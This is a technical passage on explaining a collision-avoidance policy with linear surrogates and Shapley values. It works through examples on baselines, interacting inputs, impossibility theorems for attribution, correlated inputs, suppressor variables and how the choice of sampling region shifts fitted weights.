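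For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature equals its contribution from the previous section. Each known feature adds w·x to v(S), and each unknown feature adds w times its mean. When feature j becomes known, v therefore changes by wⱼ·(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ), regardless of which features were known before. The Shapley value is an average of these changes, which are all equal, so it is the same amount. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the full proof.

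The simplification greatly reduces the computation needed. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) give the computation for an exact explanation as the number of feature groups, which is 2ⁿ for n features, multiplied by the number of states. A policy with 16 features has 65,536 groups. A linear surrogate needs only one multiplication per feature once the means are known.

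The result also depends on the scale of the output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares the Shapley values of one model's score, its probability and its yes-or-no decision. For the score, which is linear, each feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature. For the probability, it also depends on the other features, because the probability flattens out near 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the logit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. For the yes-or-no decision, a small change in the case can change the Shapley values sharply.

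### Explaining the same decision without the surrogate

The simple policy has only two inputs, so its own Shapley values are easy to calculate. Four averages are enough:

- With neither input known, the policy gives an advisory in 0.1875 of the states.
- If d is 20 m and t is unknown, it gives one with probability 0.75.
- If t is 10 s and d is unknown, it gives one with probability 0.25.
- With both known, it gives one for certain.

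If altitude becomes known first, it adds 0.75 − 0.1875 = 0.5625. If it becomes known after time, it adds 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.656. Time adds 0.0625 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.156.

| Explanation of the advisory at 20 m and 10 s | Altitude difference | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, measured from the mean | +0.34 | +0.07 | +0.41 |
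| Surrogate, measured from zero | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Policy's own Shapley values | +0.656 | +0.156 | +0.8125 |

The policy's Shapley values add up to twice as much as the surrogate's contributions measured from the mean. Nearly half of the gap comes from the "and" in the rule. Altitude alone adds 0.5625 and time alone adds 0.0625. The remaining 0.1875 of the Shapley total appears only when both conditions hold. Each input's Shapley value includes half of this joint part, 0.094, but the surrogate has no joint part because it is a weighted sum of d and t.

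The rest of the gap comes from the shape of the policy's response to altitude. The chance of an advisory stays at 0.75 from 0 to 50 m and then drops to zero. At 20 m the fitted line captures only 0.34 of the 0.5625 that altitude adds by itself. For time, the line gives 0.07, slightly more than the 0.0625 that time adds by itself.

The surrogate does well in relative terms, though. Altitude accounts for 83% of the surrogate's total and 81% of the total for the policy's Shapley values, so both correctly show which input mattered more. The close match is partly luck, since the errors for the two inputs are of similar relative size in this state.

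### From a weight to a contribution

Moving from "the weight on altitude is −0.00422 per metre" to "altitude added 0.34 to this decision" requires three premises:

1. The surrogate reproduces the policy in this state.
2. The baseline suits the question.
3. Each input adds its own amount to the output, whatever the other inputs are.

The premise that the surrogate fits the policy is the easiest to check, and it fails here. The policy's output is 1 and the surrogate's prediction is 0.60, so the contributions leave 0.40 of this decision unexplained. The 0.34 is altitude's contribution to the prediction, and it is a contribution to the decision only to the extent that the prediction matches the policy's output. An analyst could fix the fit by adding a feature that equals 1 when d is at most 50 m and t is under 30 s. The surrogate would then fit perfectly, but the whole contribution would belong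 to the new feature, which combines altitude and time, so we still wouldn't know how much each of them contributed.

The objection to using a baseline is that there are many reasonable ones, and they can give different Shapley values for the same advisory. Suppose a pilot asks why the policy issued an advisory at 20 m with 10 s left, but not in an earlier encounter at 60 m with 10 s left. With that earlier encounter as the baseline, the policy's Shapley value is 1 for altitude and 0 for time. If the earlier encounter was instead at 60 m with 35 s left, the advisory requires both changes, so each input gets 0.5. With the average state as the baseline, altitude gets about four times as much as time, because being within 50 m is rarer in the sample than being under 30 s.

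Having many possible baselines is fine if the question determines which one to use. When a pilot compares two encounters, one of them is the baseline. The average state is harder to justify because it depends on which encounters the analyst sampled, and a pilot may not care how this encounter differs from the average one. The analyst should at least report the baseline with every contribution.

### Shares when causes interact

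The oldest objection to the premise that each input adds its own amount comes from genetics. Lewontin argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974) that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the causes of an individual event. If two men lay bricks, we can count the bricks each one laid. But when one man lays all the bricks and his partner only prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar is no sensible way to work out how much of the wall each man built. Likewise, no one can say how many inches of a plant's height came from water and how many from fertiliser.

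The rule "within 50 m and under 30 s" produces an advisory only when both conditions hold. At 20 m and 10 s both do, and the advisory would disappear if either failed. By that standard the two inputs are equally necessary, and the difference between 0.656 and 0.156 looks like false precision.

Statisticians responded by asking instead how much of the variation across a population goes with each cause, with a separate term for interaction. For the simple policy, altitude accounts for 69% of the variation, time for 8% and their interaction for 23%. Lewontin objects to this as well, because the shares depend on the population. With the same policy, if encounters started 60 s before the potential collision instead of 40 s, altitude's share would drop to 43% and the interaction's would rise to 43%.

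Lewontin shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total, so a cause's share can't be read as the amount of variation that would disappear if the cause stopped varying. The simple policy's output has a variance of 0.152 over the full sample. Fixing t at 10 s raises the variance to 0.188, because altitude then makes a difference in every state, while fixing t at 35 s lowers it to zero.

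*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports wide agreement that singling out genes or environment for credit makes no sense in an individual case, and argues that analysis of variance is also badly suited to the question about populations. *Diversity and its causes*, a review of Lewontin's work, raises the question of whether the standard distribution of genotypes and environments should be a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one history produced. An analyst who samples a policy faces the same choice between a uniform grid, a selection of dangerous encounters and recorded flights.

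The objection limits what a contribution can mean, but the number is still useful. For the decision at 20 m and 10 s, only the joint part, 0.1875, is in dispute. The split between altitude and time would be 0.75 to 0.0625 if altitude received all of it, and 0.5625 to 0.25 if time did. Altitude contributes more either way. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single figure, and for two inputs it takes no extra work. However, the range can be too wide to help. When contributions are measured from the encounter at 60 m and 35 s, the entire output is joint, so any split from 0 to 1 is possible.

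Lewontin's real object of study is the norm of reaction, the table of outcomes for every combination of genotype and environment. Researchers can observe only fragments of this table for human traits. An analyst of policies has an advantage over a geneticist because the equivalent table is the policy itself, which the analyst can query at any combination of inputs.

### What attributions cannot reveal about small changes

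*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive contribution does not guarantee that increasing the input would raise the output, and that a contribution of zero does not guarantee that changing the input would have no effect. People often use contributions to make such predictions. For example, the paper cites an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

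The theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's contribution is what it would be if its function were the whole model. Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

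A one-input example shows what goes wrong. Let t be uniform from 0 to 40 s, and consider the decision at t = 10 s for three policies:

| Policy | Advisory at 10 s? | Share of states with an advisory | Contribution of t | Effect of one second less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise when t is under 30 s | yes | 0.75 | 0.25 | none |
| Advise when t is 10 s or more | yes | 0.75 | 0.25 | advisory disappears |
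| Advise when t is under 20 s | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

With one input, completeness requires the contribution to equal the output minus the average output. The policies "under 30 s" and "10 s or more" have the same contribution, even though they react differently to a small change. The policy "under 20 s" reacts just as "under 30 s" does near 10 s, but its contribution is different. The contribution depends on the policy's output in states far from the decision, because the average includes them.

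Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general result by treating the analyst's task as a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature near x" and "the output falls". Sensitivity here has its statistical meaning, the worst-case probability of detecting that the alternative hypothesis is true. Specificity is the worst-case probability of leaving the original hypothesis in place when it is true. For any test that uses only the contribution,

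specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already meets this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1, which is no better than ignoring the model and choosing the alternative 90% of the time.

The theorem requires that the baseline include some cases outside the neighbourhood of x, and that the class of possible models contain piecewise linear functions that behave in any chosen way near x and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly.

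The policies in the table are contrived, and a network trained on real data may behave more regularly. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a proof and experiments. They prove that for a simple family of one-input polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the contribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted which way the output changed, or whether it changed substantially. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

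Local methods such as LIME and the plain gradient, which use only the model's behavior near the case, did much better on some of the tabular data but no better than guessing on images. The tabular result is relevant to policies with a few physical inputs, but the same methods failed on many other tabular tasks, and nothing showed in advance where they would work.

Another reply is that a contribution is meant to divide up the difference between an output and a baseline, which it does correctly, and not to predict the effect of a small change. The decision at 20 m and 10 s supports this view. Time's Shapley value of 0.156 correctly describes how this state compares with the average one, even though a few seconds more or less would change nothing. This reply defends the definition, but it means that contributions can't be relied on to predict the effects of small changes, which many readers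 want an explanation to do.

A linear surrogate is exempt from the theorem only with respect to its own predictions. Its weights give the exact effect of any change in the features on those predictions, but whether the policy would respond in the same way depends on how well the surrogate fits it near the state in question.

For questions about specific changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to test ten features for an effect on the output, with a sensitivity above 90% and no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply. The simple policy needs far fewer. Starting from 20 m and 10 s, an analyst can vary one input at a time, stepping d from 0 to 200 m in single metres and t from 0 to 40 s in single seconds. These 242 queries show that the advisory continues until the altitude difference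 passes 50 m or the time reaches 30 s, which cannot be read from any set of weights or contributions.

### Actions, predicted returns and performance

Even with a good fit and a sensible baseline, a contribution explains only the output that the analyst chose. It is easy to choose the wrong output for a policy, because the action, the predicted return and the actual return (the total reward that the policy collects from a state onwards) are closely related. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that explaining one of these does not explain the others.

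The example is a small grid in which the best move is north from every square, so knowing the position never changes what the policy does. The predicted return is 8 in the two squares farther from the goal and 9 in the two nearer ones, for an average of 8.5. In either of the farther squares, knowing the vertical coordinate lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8, so the coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5 there. The coordinate helps to predict the return but contributes nothing to the policy's choice or performance.

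Conversely, a feature can contribute to performance but not to the predicted return. In one noughts and crosses position, the policy must block its opponent's line or lose, and two of the opponent's marks reveal the threat. Perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero, and every square has a Shapley value of zero for the prediction. To measure the contribution to performance, Beechey and colleagues compare the returns the policy would earn with and without the information. The two marks then have the largest values, as a player would expect.

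The 2025 paper separates the three targets in a single example. A vehicle passes two junctions, each with a sign that shows a direction and a distance. At the first junction it turns right, although the left turn leads to the goal by a route of the same length. At the second it turns left, and a right turn would take it off the map. Either item on the sign is enough to identify the correct turn, so direction and distance have equal Shapley values throughout:

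| Shapley value of each item on the sign | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Return actually earned | 0 | +2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but makes no difference to the result. It also lowers the predicted return, because it shows that the vehicle is still far from its goal. At the second junction, a vehicle that could not see the sign would leave the map half the time, so its expected return would be 4 instead of 9.

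The distinction matters for collision avoidance because ACAS X's scores are predicted returns. A surrogate fitted to one action's score therefore explains a prediction, while one fitted to the advisory or to a difference between scores explains a choice. Neither measures how much an input contributes to safety. Beechey and colleagues would measure that for one state by hiding the input from the policy in that state only, so that the policy acts on the remaining inputs there and on all its inputs everywhere else. For an aircraft, the analyst would then simulate the encounters and compare the results.

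Numbered actions are a problem for Shapley values, as they are for linear fits. Calculating a Shapley value involves averaging the output over unknown features, and an average of action numbers may not correspond to any action. Beechey and colleagues therefore explain the probability of each discrete action.

They warn against treating any of these values as a description of cause and effect or of a policy's internal reasoning. In their Minesweeper example, unopened squares that hide mines had negative contributions to the return. One possible explanation is that seeing such a square makes the policy more likely to open it. The contributions to the return could not confirm this, so they also calculated contributions to the probability of opening each square and found that the unopened squares did raise that probability.

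## When inputs move together: which weights the data can determine

The fits so far used independently drawn values of altitude and time, so each weight had a single best value. In recorded encounters, inputs often rise and fall together, and many sets of weights can then fit equally well. A weight is identifiable if it has the same value in every best-fitting set.

Suppose every intruder closes at 300 m/s. The range, or horizontal distance between the aircraft, is then 300·t metres in every sampled state. The earlier fit to "any advisory" gave t a weight of −0.0281 per second, for a policy that reads t and ignores range. A surrogate with a weight of −0.0000938 per metre on range and none on t makes exactly the same predictions. So does any mix of the two that satisfies

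w_t + 300·w_range = −0.0281

| Weight on t, per second | Weight on range, per metre | R² |
|---|---|---|
| −0.0281 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0 | −0.0000938 | 0.56 |
| −0.0141 | −0.0000469 | 0.56 |
| +0.0281 | −0.0001875 | 0.56 |

In the last row even the sign of the weight on t has changed. More encounters at 300 m/s would not help, because the range column would still be 300 times the time column, so the matrix XᵀUX would still have no inverse. The data do determine the sum on the left of the equation, which is the combined effect of one more second to collision and the 300 m of range that comes with it. An analyst can safely report that sum, but not how it is split between the two inputs.

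The division matters when the closing speed changes. A policy that gives advisories below 30 s and one that gives them below 9,000 m act the same way for every intruder in the sample. The range policy would give its advisory 60 s before the potential collision if the intruder were closing at 150 m/s, but only 20 s before if it were closing at 450 m/s.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem for models of any kind in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If the inputs always obey a constraint such as range − 300·t = 0, adding any multiple of its left-hand side to the model's formula doesn't change the output on the data. The resulting formulas all fit equally well, however much of this data is collected.

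### How ridge and lasso settle the tie

Analysts often add a ridge or lasso penalty when features are correlated. Ridge always returns a single set of weights, but how it divides the effect between the features depends on their units. A weak ridge penalty selects, from the equally good fits, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. With range in metres, a tiny weight on range is enough, so range accounts for practically all of the combined effect. With range in kilometres, the weights are −0.0258 per second and −0.0077 per kilometre, and time accounts for 92% of the effect. If the analyst standardises the features first, each accounts for exactly half.

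The lasso goes further and puts all the weight on one input, which is range when range is measured in metres and time when it is measured in kilometres. Once the inputs are standardised, the lasso penalty no longer determines how the weight is split, because it is the same for every split with matching signs. A common type of solver starts with all weights at zero and updates them one at a time, so it puts all the weight on whichever column comes first. Reordering the columns would then change the explanation from "the policy uses time" to "the policy uses range".

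None of these answers is evidence about the policy. The time policy and the range policy produce identical tables of states and advisories, and a method that works only from the table must return the same weights for both. Penalties still help make predictions stable at the usual closing speed.

### Near ties and how to detect them

Exact ties are easy to find because the least-squares formula fails. Near ties are more dangerous, since the formula returns definite numbers that may be mostly noise. The standard check is the variance inflation factor (VIF). To calculate it for feature j, the analyst predicts that feature from all the others by linear regression and takes the R² of that fit:

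VIFⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 − Rⱼ²)

A VIF of 1 means that the other features do not help predict this one. In the standard regression model, the weight's variance is proportional to the VIF, so its standard error is proportional to the square root of the VIF. Analysts commonly treat values above 5 or 10 as a warning.

If closing speeds vary evenly between 290 and 310 m/s, independently of t, range still predicts time with an R² of 0.9985. The VIF is 676, so the standard error is 26 times what it would be if range and time were uncorrelated. With 1,000 states, it rises from 0.0008 to about 0.02, nearly as large as the weight. If speeds vary from 200 to 400 m/s instead, the VIF falls to 7.75 and the standard error to below 0.003.

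Bootstrap intervals show the same instability without relying on a formula for the standard error. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded states, with replacement, refits the surrogate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of each feature's fitted weights form its interval. If the states come from simulated encounters, redrawing whole encounters is better than redrawing single states.

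For speeds between 290 and 310 m/s, the interval for the weight on t would run from roughly −0.08 to +0.02, so the weight could be positive or negative. The interval for w_t + 300·w_range would be much narrower, about −0.030 to −0.027. Together, the intervals show that the policy responds to at least one of the two inputs, but the sample is not enough to determine which.

Bootstrap intervals for a penalised fit can be narrow even when the data can't determine the individual weights. If two standardised features are exactly tied, ridge splits their effect equally between them in every redrawn sample. The intervals then measure how consistently the penalty makes that split, so the analyst should calculate the VIFs before looking at any intervals.

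### Correlations that the policy creates

The choice of encounters fixed the closing speed, but a policy also creates correlations between inputs. In the head-on problem, a climb advisory makes the own aircraft climb at 5 m/s. In the states recorded a few seconds later, the previous advisory is "climb" and the vertical rate is near 5 m/s. Under the simple policy, h is also positive in these states, because the policy advises a climb only when the own aircraft is above the intruder.

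In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) study what happens when a policy learns from correlations of this kind, an effect they call policy confounding. In one example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step. At first it has to remember the signal. Once it always takes one path after green and another after purple, its location reveals which signal it saw, and it can forget the signal without losing reward.

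Suau and colleagues tested whether agents forget by training them in the ordinary maze and then placing them in a version with ice in the middle, which made them slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal. A surrogate fitted to ordinary runs could not have revealed this, because a policy that uses the signal and one that uses the location act identically in those runs.

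In another of their mazes, the agent sees its column and its row, but the best route never enters the bottom row. The row is therefore the same in every recorded state, so a surrogate cannot separate the row's weight from the constant b. The agent had learned to ignore the row, and it failed when a diversion sign forced it down.

More varied experience often prevented the problem. Agents that learned only from their current policy's runs did badly off their usual paths. Those that also learned from a store of 100,000 earlier experiences coped well, but in the icy maze a store of 10,000 was too small. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones also helped there, but random noise was not enough in a third maze, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door. These are all small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the effect is in realistic settings. The follow-up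 paper *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five other studies that report evidence of the effect.

The follow-up also separates policy confounding from confounding in imitation learning, where the learner plays no part in creating the correlations. A linear surrogate is like an imitator in this respect, so it inherits the correlations in the policy's recorded behaviour even if the policy itself has learned no shortcut. Suau and colleagues note that tables are less exposed to policy confounding than neural networks because each state has its own entry. But a surrogate for the ACAS X table would still inherit correlations, because the states an aircraft visits while following the table are correlated.

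An analyst can weaken these correlations by starting encounters from unusual states, or by overriding some advisories at random and recording what the policy would choose next. The recorded choices are still the policy's own, because the overrides change only how the aircraft reached each state. Random overrides break the link between the previous advisory and the vertical rate, but they don't change a fixed closing speed.

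### Changing one input at a time

The direct remedy is to change one input, hold the others fixed, and query the policy. In a state with 35 s left and a range of 10,500 m, neither the time policy nor the range policy gives an advisory. If we keep the time at 35 s and reduce the range to 7,500 m, the range policy gives an advisory and the time policy does not. We can therefore tell the two policies apart with one query, which we could not do with even a million recorded encounters at 300 m/s.

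A sample built entirely this way determines both weights. If t is uniform from 0 to 40 s and range is independently uniform from 0 to 12,000 m, the time policy gets a weight of −0.0281 on t and 0 on range, and the range policy gets 0 on t and −0.0000938 on range.

However, some of the new states cannot exist. A range of 7,500 m with 35 s left implies a closing speed of 214 m/s, which is possible but absent from the data. A range of 12,000 m with 5 s left implies 2,400 m/s, about seven times the speed of sound. In the independent sample, 42% of the states imply a closing speed below 100 m/s or above 600 m/s, and the policy was not designed for such states.

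The policy's answers to impossible inputs can badly distort the weights. Suppose a time policy also checks its sensors and withholds the advisory if range and time imply a speed outside 100 to 600 m/s. In real encounters the check triggers only if a sensor fails, but in the independent sample it triggers constantly, especially at short times, and the weight on t drops from −0.0281 to −0.0031. A reader would conclude that time hardly matters, even though the policy decides by time alone in every possible encounter.

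Here the analyst can avoid the problem by varying the closing speed instead of the range. If the analyst draws t and the speed independently, with speeds between 200 and 400 m/s, and computes the range as speed × t, every sampled state is possible. The weights are then −0.0281 and 0, with or without the sensor check. The VIF of 7.75 means that the analyst needs more samples than with independent inputs, but extra queries are easy to run. This method requires knowing how the inputs depend on each other, which is easy for range and time but much harder for the pixels of a video game.

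### Real states or independently varied ones

Researchers disagree about which kind of state an explanation should use. The dispute developed over Shapley values, which require the average output when some inputs are unknown. To compute that average, the analyst can draw the unknown inputs from values that occur with the known ones, which keeps the states realistic, or draw them without regard to the known ones, which produces impossible combinations.

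Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the version that ignores the link. They argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding quantities affect each other in the world, so we should measure an input's effect by setting it and leaving the others alone. In their example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has two inputs that are always equal. Realistic averaging gives x₂ a non-zero Shapley value, although the output doesn't depend on x₂.

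The same happens with range and time. When the time policy gives an advisory at 10 s, its output is 0.25 above the average. Realistic averaging splits this equally between time and range, 0.125 each, because a range of 3,000 m implies that 10 s remain. Independent averaging assigns all 0.25 to time.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, including models of smartphone motion data, and found smaller errors with independent averaging. This adds little to the argument, because they measured error against the linear contribution, w·(x − mean of x), and so had already assumed that an input with zero weight deserves zero credit.

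Frye and colleagues argue for averaging over realistic states, partly because a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is uncontrolled. They trained a detector to spot outliers in synthetic data with 20 features, where every outlier was one because its first five features broke the usual pattern. The detector was 100% accurate, but explanations based on independent averaging failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. The averaging had itself created outliers by splicing normal cases together. Realistic averaging made far fewer errors.

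Their other objection to independent averaging is that it lets a developer hide what a model does. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data. Independent averaging gave sex a value of zero in the retrained network, while realistic averaging gave similar explanations for both. The retrained network could make its predictions without using sex directly because other inputs carry much the same information.

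Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about which inputs a policy reads. A method that gives range weight because it is correlated with time doesn't help an engineer who wants to know what will happen when the range sensor fails. The hidden-dependence objection is correct about a different question, whether decisions differ between groups of people. The objection about uncontrolled behaviour does apply to policies, as the sensor check shows, but it is a reason to keep the altered states physically possible, not to leave the correlations intact.

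The same choice arises when sampling inputs for a linear surrogate. LIME varies inputs independently. According to Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, when LIME explains a model that is already linear, its weights are approximately proportional to the model's own. The weights of a surrogate fitted to recorded flights are not guaranteed to be even approximately proportional to the model's.

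### Inputs that only correct other inputs

Even a well-determined weight can be misleading. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of two channels in a brain recording. The first contains the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equally large even though the second channel contains nothing about the brain process under study.

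Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input, and it can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class, and the other channel has a correlation of 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, with twice as much weight on the uninformative channel as on the informative one.

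An altimeter with a known bias plays the same part in collision avoidance. Suppose the policy receives the measured relative altitude m, which equals the true h plus a bias, and also receives the bias. It subtracts the bias and then follows the simple head-on rule. To keep the arithmetic easy, let h and the bias be independent and uniform from −50 to 50 m. Among states with an advisory, coded +1 for climb and −1 for descend, the surrogate is

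predicted output = 0.03·m − 0.03·bias

and its R² is 0.75. Without the bias input, R² falls to 0.375. The bias has as large a weight as the altitude, although its correlation with the advisory is zero.

The VIF is only 2 for both inputs, so it would not draw attention to this. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports a suppression effect between two predictors with a VIF of 1.10. Removing the correlation does not solve the problem either. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) finds that the suppressor still has a non-zero weight after whitening, which transforms the inputs so that they are uncorrelated. Of the methods it compares, only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence.

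Wilming and colleagues worked out how popular explanation methods treat a suppressor in a two-input problem. LIME, Integrated Gradients, the usual Shapley values and permutation importance, which shuffles one input and measures the loss of accuracy, all assign it importance. Methods based on how each input varies together with the model's output assign it none.

One such method, the pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in the 2013 paper, replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's prediction. In the altimeter example, the prediction equals 0.03·h, so the covariance is 0.03 × 833.3 = 25 for the measured altitude and 0 for the bias. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this to local surrogates such as LIME's by working out how the inputs near a case vary with the surrogate's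 output. The method uses that output because using the true answer would explain the task instead of the model.

Looking at one input at a time misses inputs that matter only in combination. For the simple policy's signed advisory code, a pattern would leave out time, as the linear fit did. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge this limitation and try to keep the combinations while removing the suppressors.

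One example is a blood glucose test taken after breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose, so at a given glucose level, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely because breakfast accounts for more of the reading. Ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrates a negative value, as if eating a large breakfast protected against diabetes. A modified version calculates what would happen if someone set the other inputs instead of observing them, and it gives carbohydrates a value of zero. This version requires a diagram of which quantities cause which, and in general the data alone cannot supply one.

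### Is a large weight on the bias an error?

The answer depends on what the reader wants to change. Consider an encounter with 10 s left in which the own aircraft is 20 m above the intruder:

| Situation | Measured altitude | Bias input | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter correct | 20 m | 0 m | climb |
| Only the bias input changes | 20 m | 40 m | descend |
| The altimeter really develops a 40 m bias | 60 m | 40 m | climb |

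Changing the bias input alone reverses the advisory. The policy uses this input, and a weight of −0.03 correctly shows the direction of its effect. But the weight doesn't mean that aircraft with biased altimeters need to descend more often, or that the policy treats them differently. When the altimeter itself changes, both inputs change together and the advisory stays the same.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that explaining the model's function alone does not serve people's purposes, such as finding faults in a model or deciding what to change in the world. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who saw a large weight on age could wrongly reject the model. Similarly, a hiring model with a large weight on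 sex could be discriminating or could be removing an effect of sex from another input, and the weight alone does not show which.

This objection is right about the conclusions people draw, and it applies to policies whenever an expert judges an input's weight by whether the input "should" matter. But replacing the weight with a covariance would hide information an engineer needs. Suppose the altimeter reads 40 m too high and the bias input is stuck at zero. An aircraft 20 m below the intruder then appears to be 20 m above it, and the policy commands a climb towards the intruder. The covariance for the bias is zero and does not reveal this failure, while the weight of −0.03 shows how strongly the policy depends on a correct bias reading.

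## How the choice of region changes the weights

The simple head-on policy has one fixed rule, but its surrogate's weights depend on which states the analyst samples. With the signed code and altitudes within 50 m of the intruder, the weight on h was 0.0225 per metre. Suppose we now draw h uniformly from −H to H, with H at least 50 m, and keep t uniform from 0 to 40 s. The covariance of h with the output is then 937.5/H and the variance of h is H²/3, so

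weight on h = 2,812.5 ÷ H³

Increasing H from 50 to 200 cuts the weight 64-fold, to 0.00035 per metre, with no change to the policy. The wider region only adds states with no advisory, which flatten the fitted line. Standardising the weight makes the drop smaller, but the standardised weight still falls from 0.65 to 0.04.

| Altitudes sampled (m) | Weight on h, per metre | Weight on t, per second | R² |
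|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.56 |
| −100 to 100 | 0.0028 | 0 | 0.07 |
| −200 to 200 | 0.00035 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 0 to 50 | 0 | −0.0281 | 0.56 |
| −50 to 0 | 0 | +0.0281 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | −0.0113 | −0.0141 | 0.56 |
| −100 to 0 | −0.0113 | +0.0141 | 0.56 |
| 50 to 200 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

If we sample only altitudes from 0 to 50 m, the ranking reverses. In this range, whether the policy climbs or does nothing depends only on time, so all the weight is on t. From −50 to 0 m, the weight on t has the opposite sign because the advisory there is a descent, coded −1, instead of a climb. These two effects cancelled in the original fit.

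Even the sign of the weight on h can change. The weight is positive over the range from −100 to 100 m but negative in each half of it. In the upper half, gaining altitude takes the aircraft out of the band where the policy advises a climb, and in the lower half, into the band where it advises a descent. The positive weight for the whole range comes from the jump from descent to climb at h = 0, which neither half contains. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

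Above 50 m, both weights are zero because the policy never gives an advisory there. An analyst who sampled only those states might conclude that the policy does not use altitude, even though altitude is the reason it gives no advisory. A zero weight means that the input has no linear effect on the output within the region, but the policy may still use that input.

### Shrinking the region around one state

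It might seem that a small enough region would settle the matter. For a smooth score it does. Suppose that at some fixed time the score for climb minus the score for descend is 0.01·h − 0.000001·h³. This invented difference rises with altitude at first and returns to zero at 100 m, where neither manoeuvre is needed. If h is uniform from −δ to δ, the fitted weight is

0.01 − 0.0000006·δ²

The weight is 0.004 per metre for δ = 100, 0.0085 for δ = 50 and 0.0099 for δ = 10. As δ shrinks, the weight approaches 0.01, the slope of the score difference at h = 0. With several inputs, the weights approach the gradient, which is the list of the function's slopes at the state, one for each input. This happens because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region.

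A policy's actions stay constant and then switch. Away from a switch, a small region contains a single action and every weight is zero. If the region is centred on a switch from 0 to 1 and has half-width δ, the weight is 3/(4δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks. R² is 0.75 at every width, so the same fairly high R² can accompany a weight of almost any size.

Most states lie some distance from a switch. Take t = 20 s, with h inside the 50 m band, and ask whether the policy gives any advisory. The switch at 30 s is 10 s away, and the weight on t depends on how far the region extends on either side of 20 s:

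| Half-width δ (s) | Weight on t, per second | R² |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 0 | undefined |
| 12 | −0.0191 | 0.23 |
| 15 | −0.0278 | 0.42 |
| 17.3 | −0.0289 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −0.0281 | 0.56 |

No row gives the "true" local weight. For regions of up to 10 s, the surrogate correctly shows that small changes have no effect. For larger regions, the weight reflects the switch at 30 s and depends on how much of the region lies past it.

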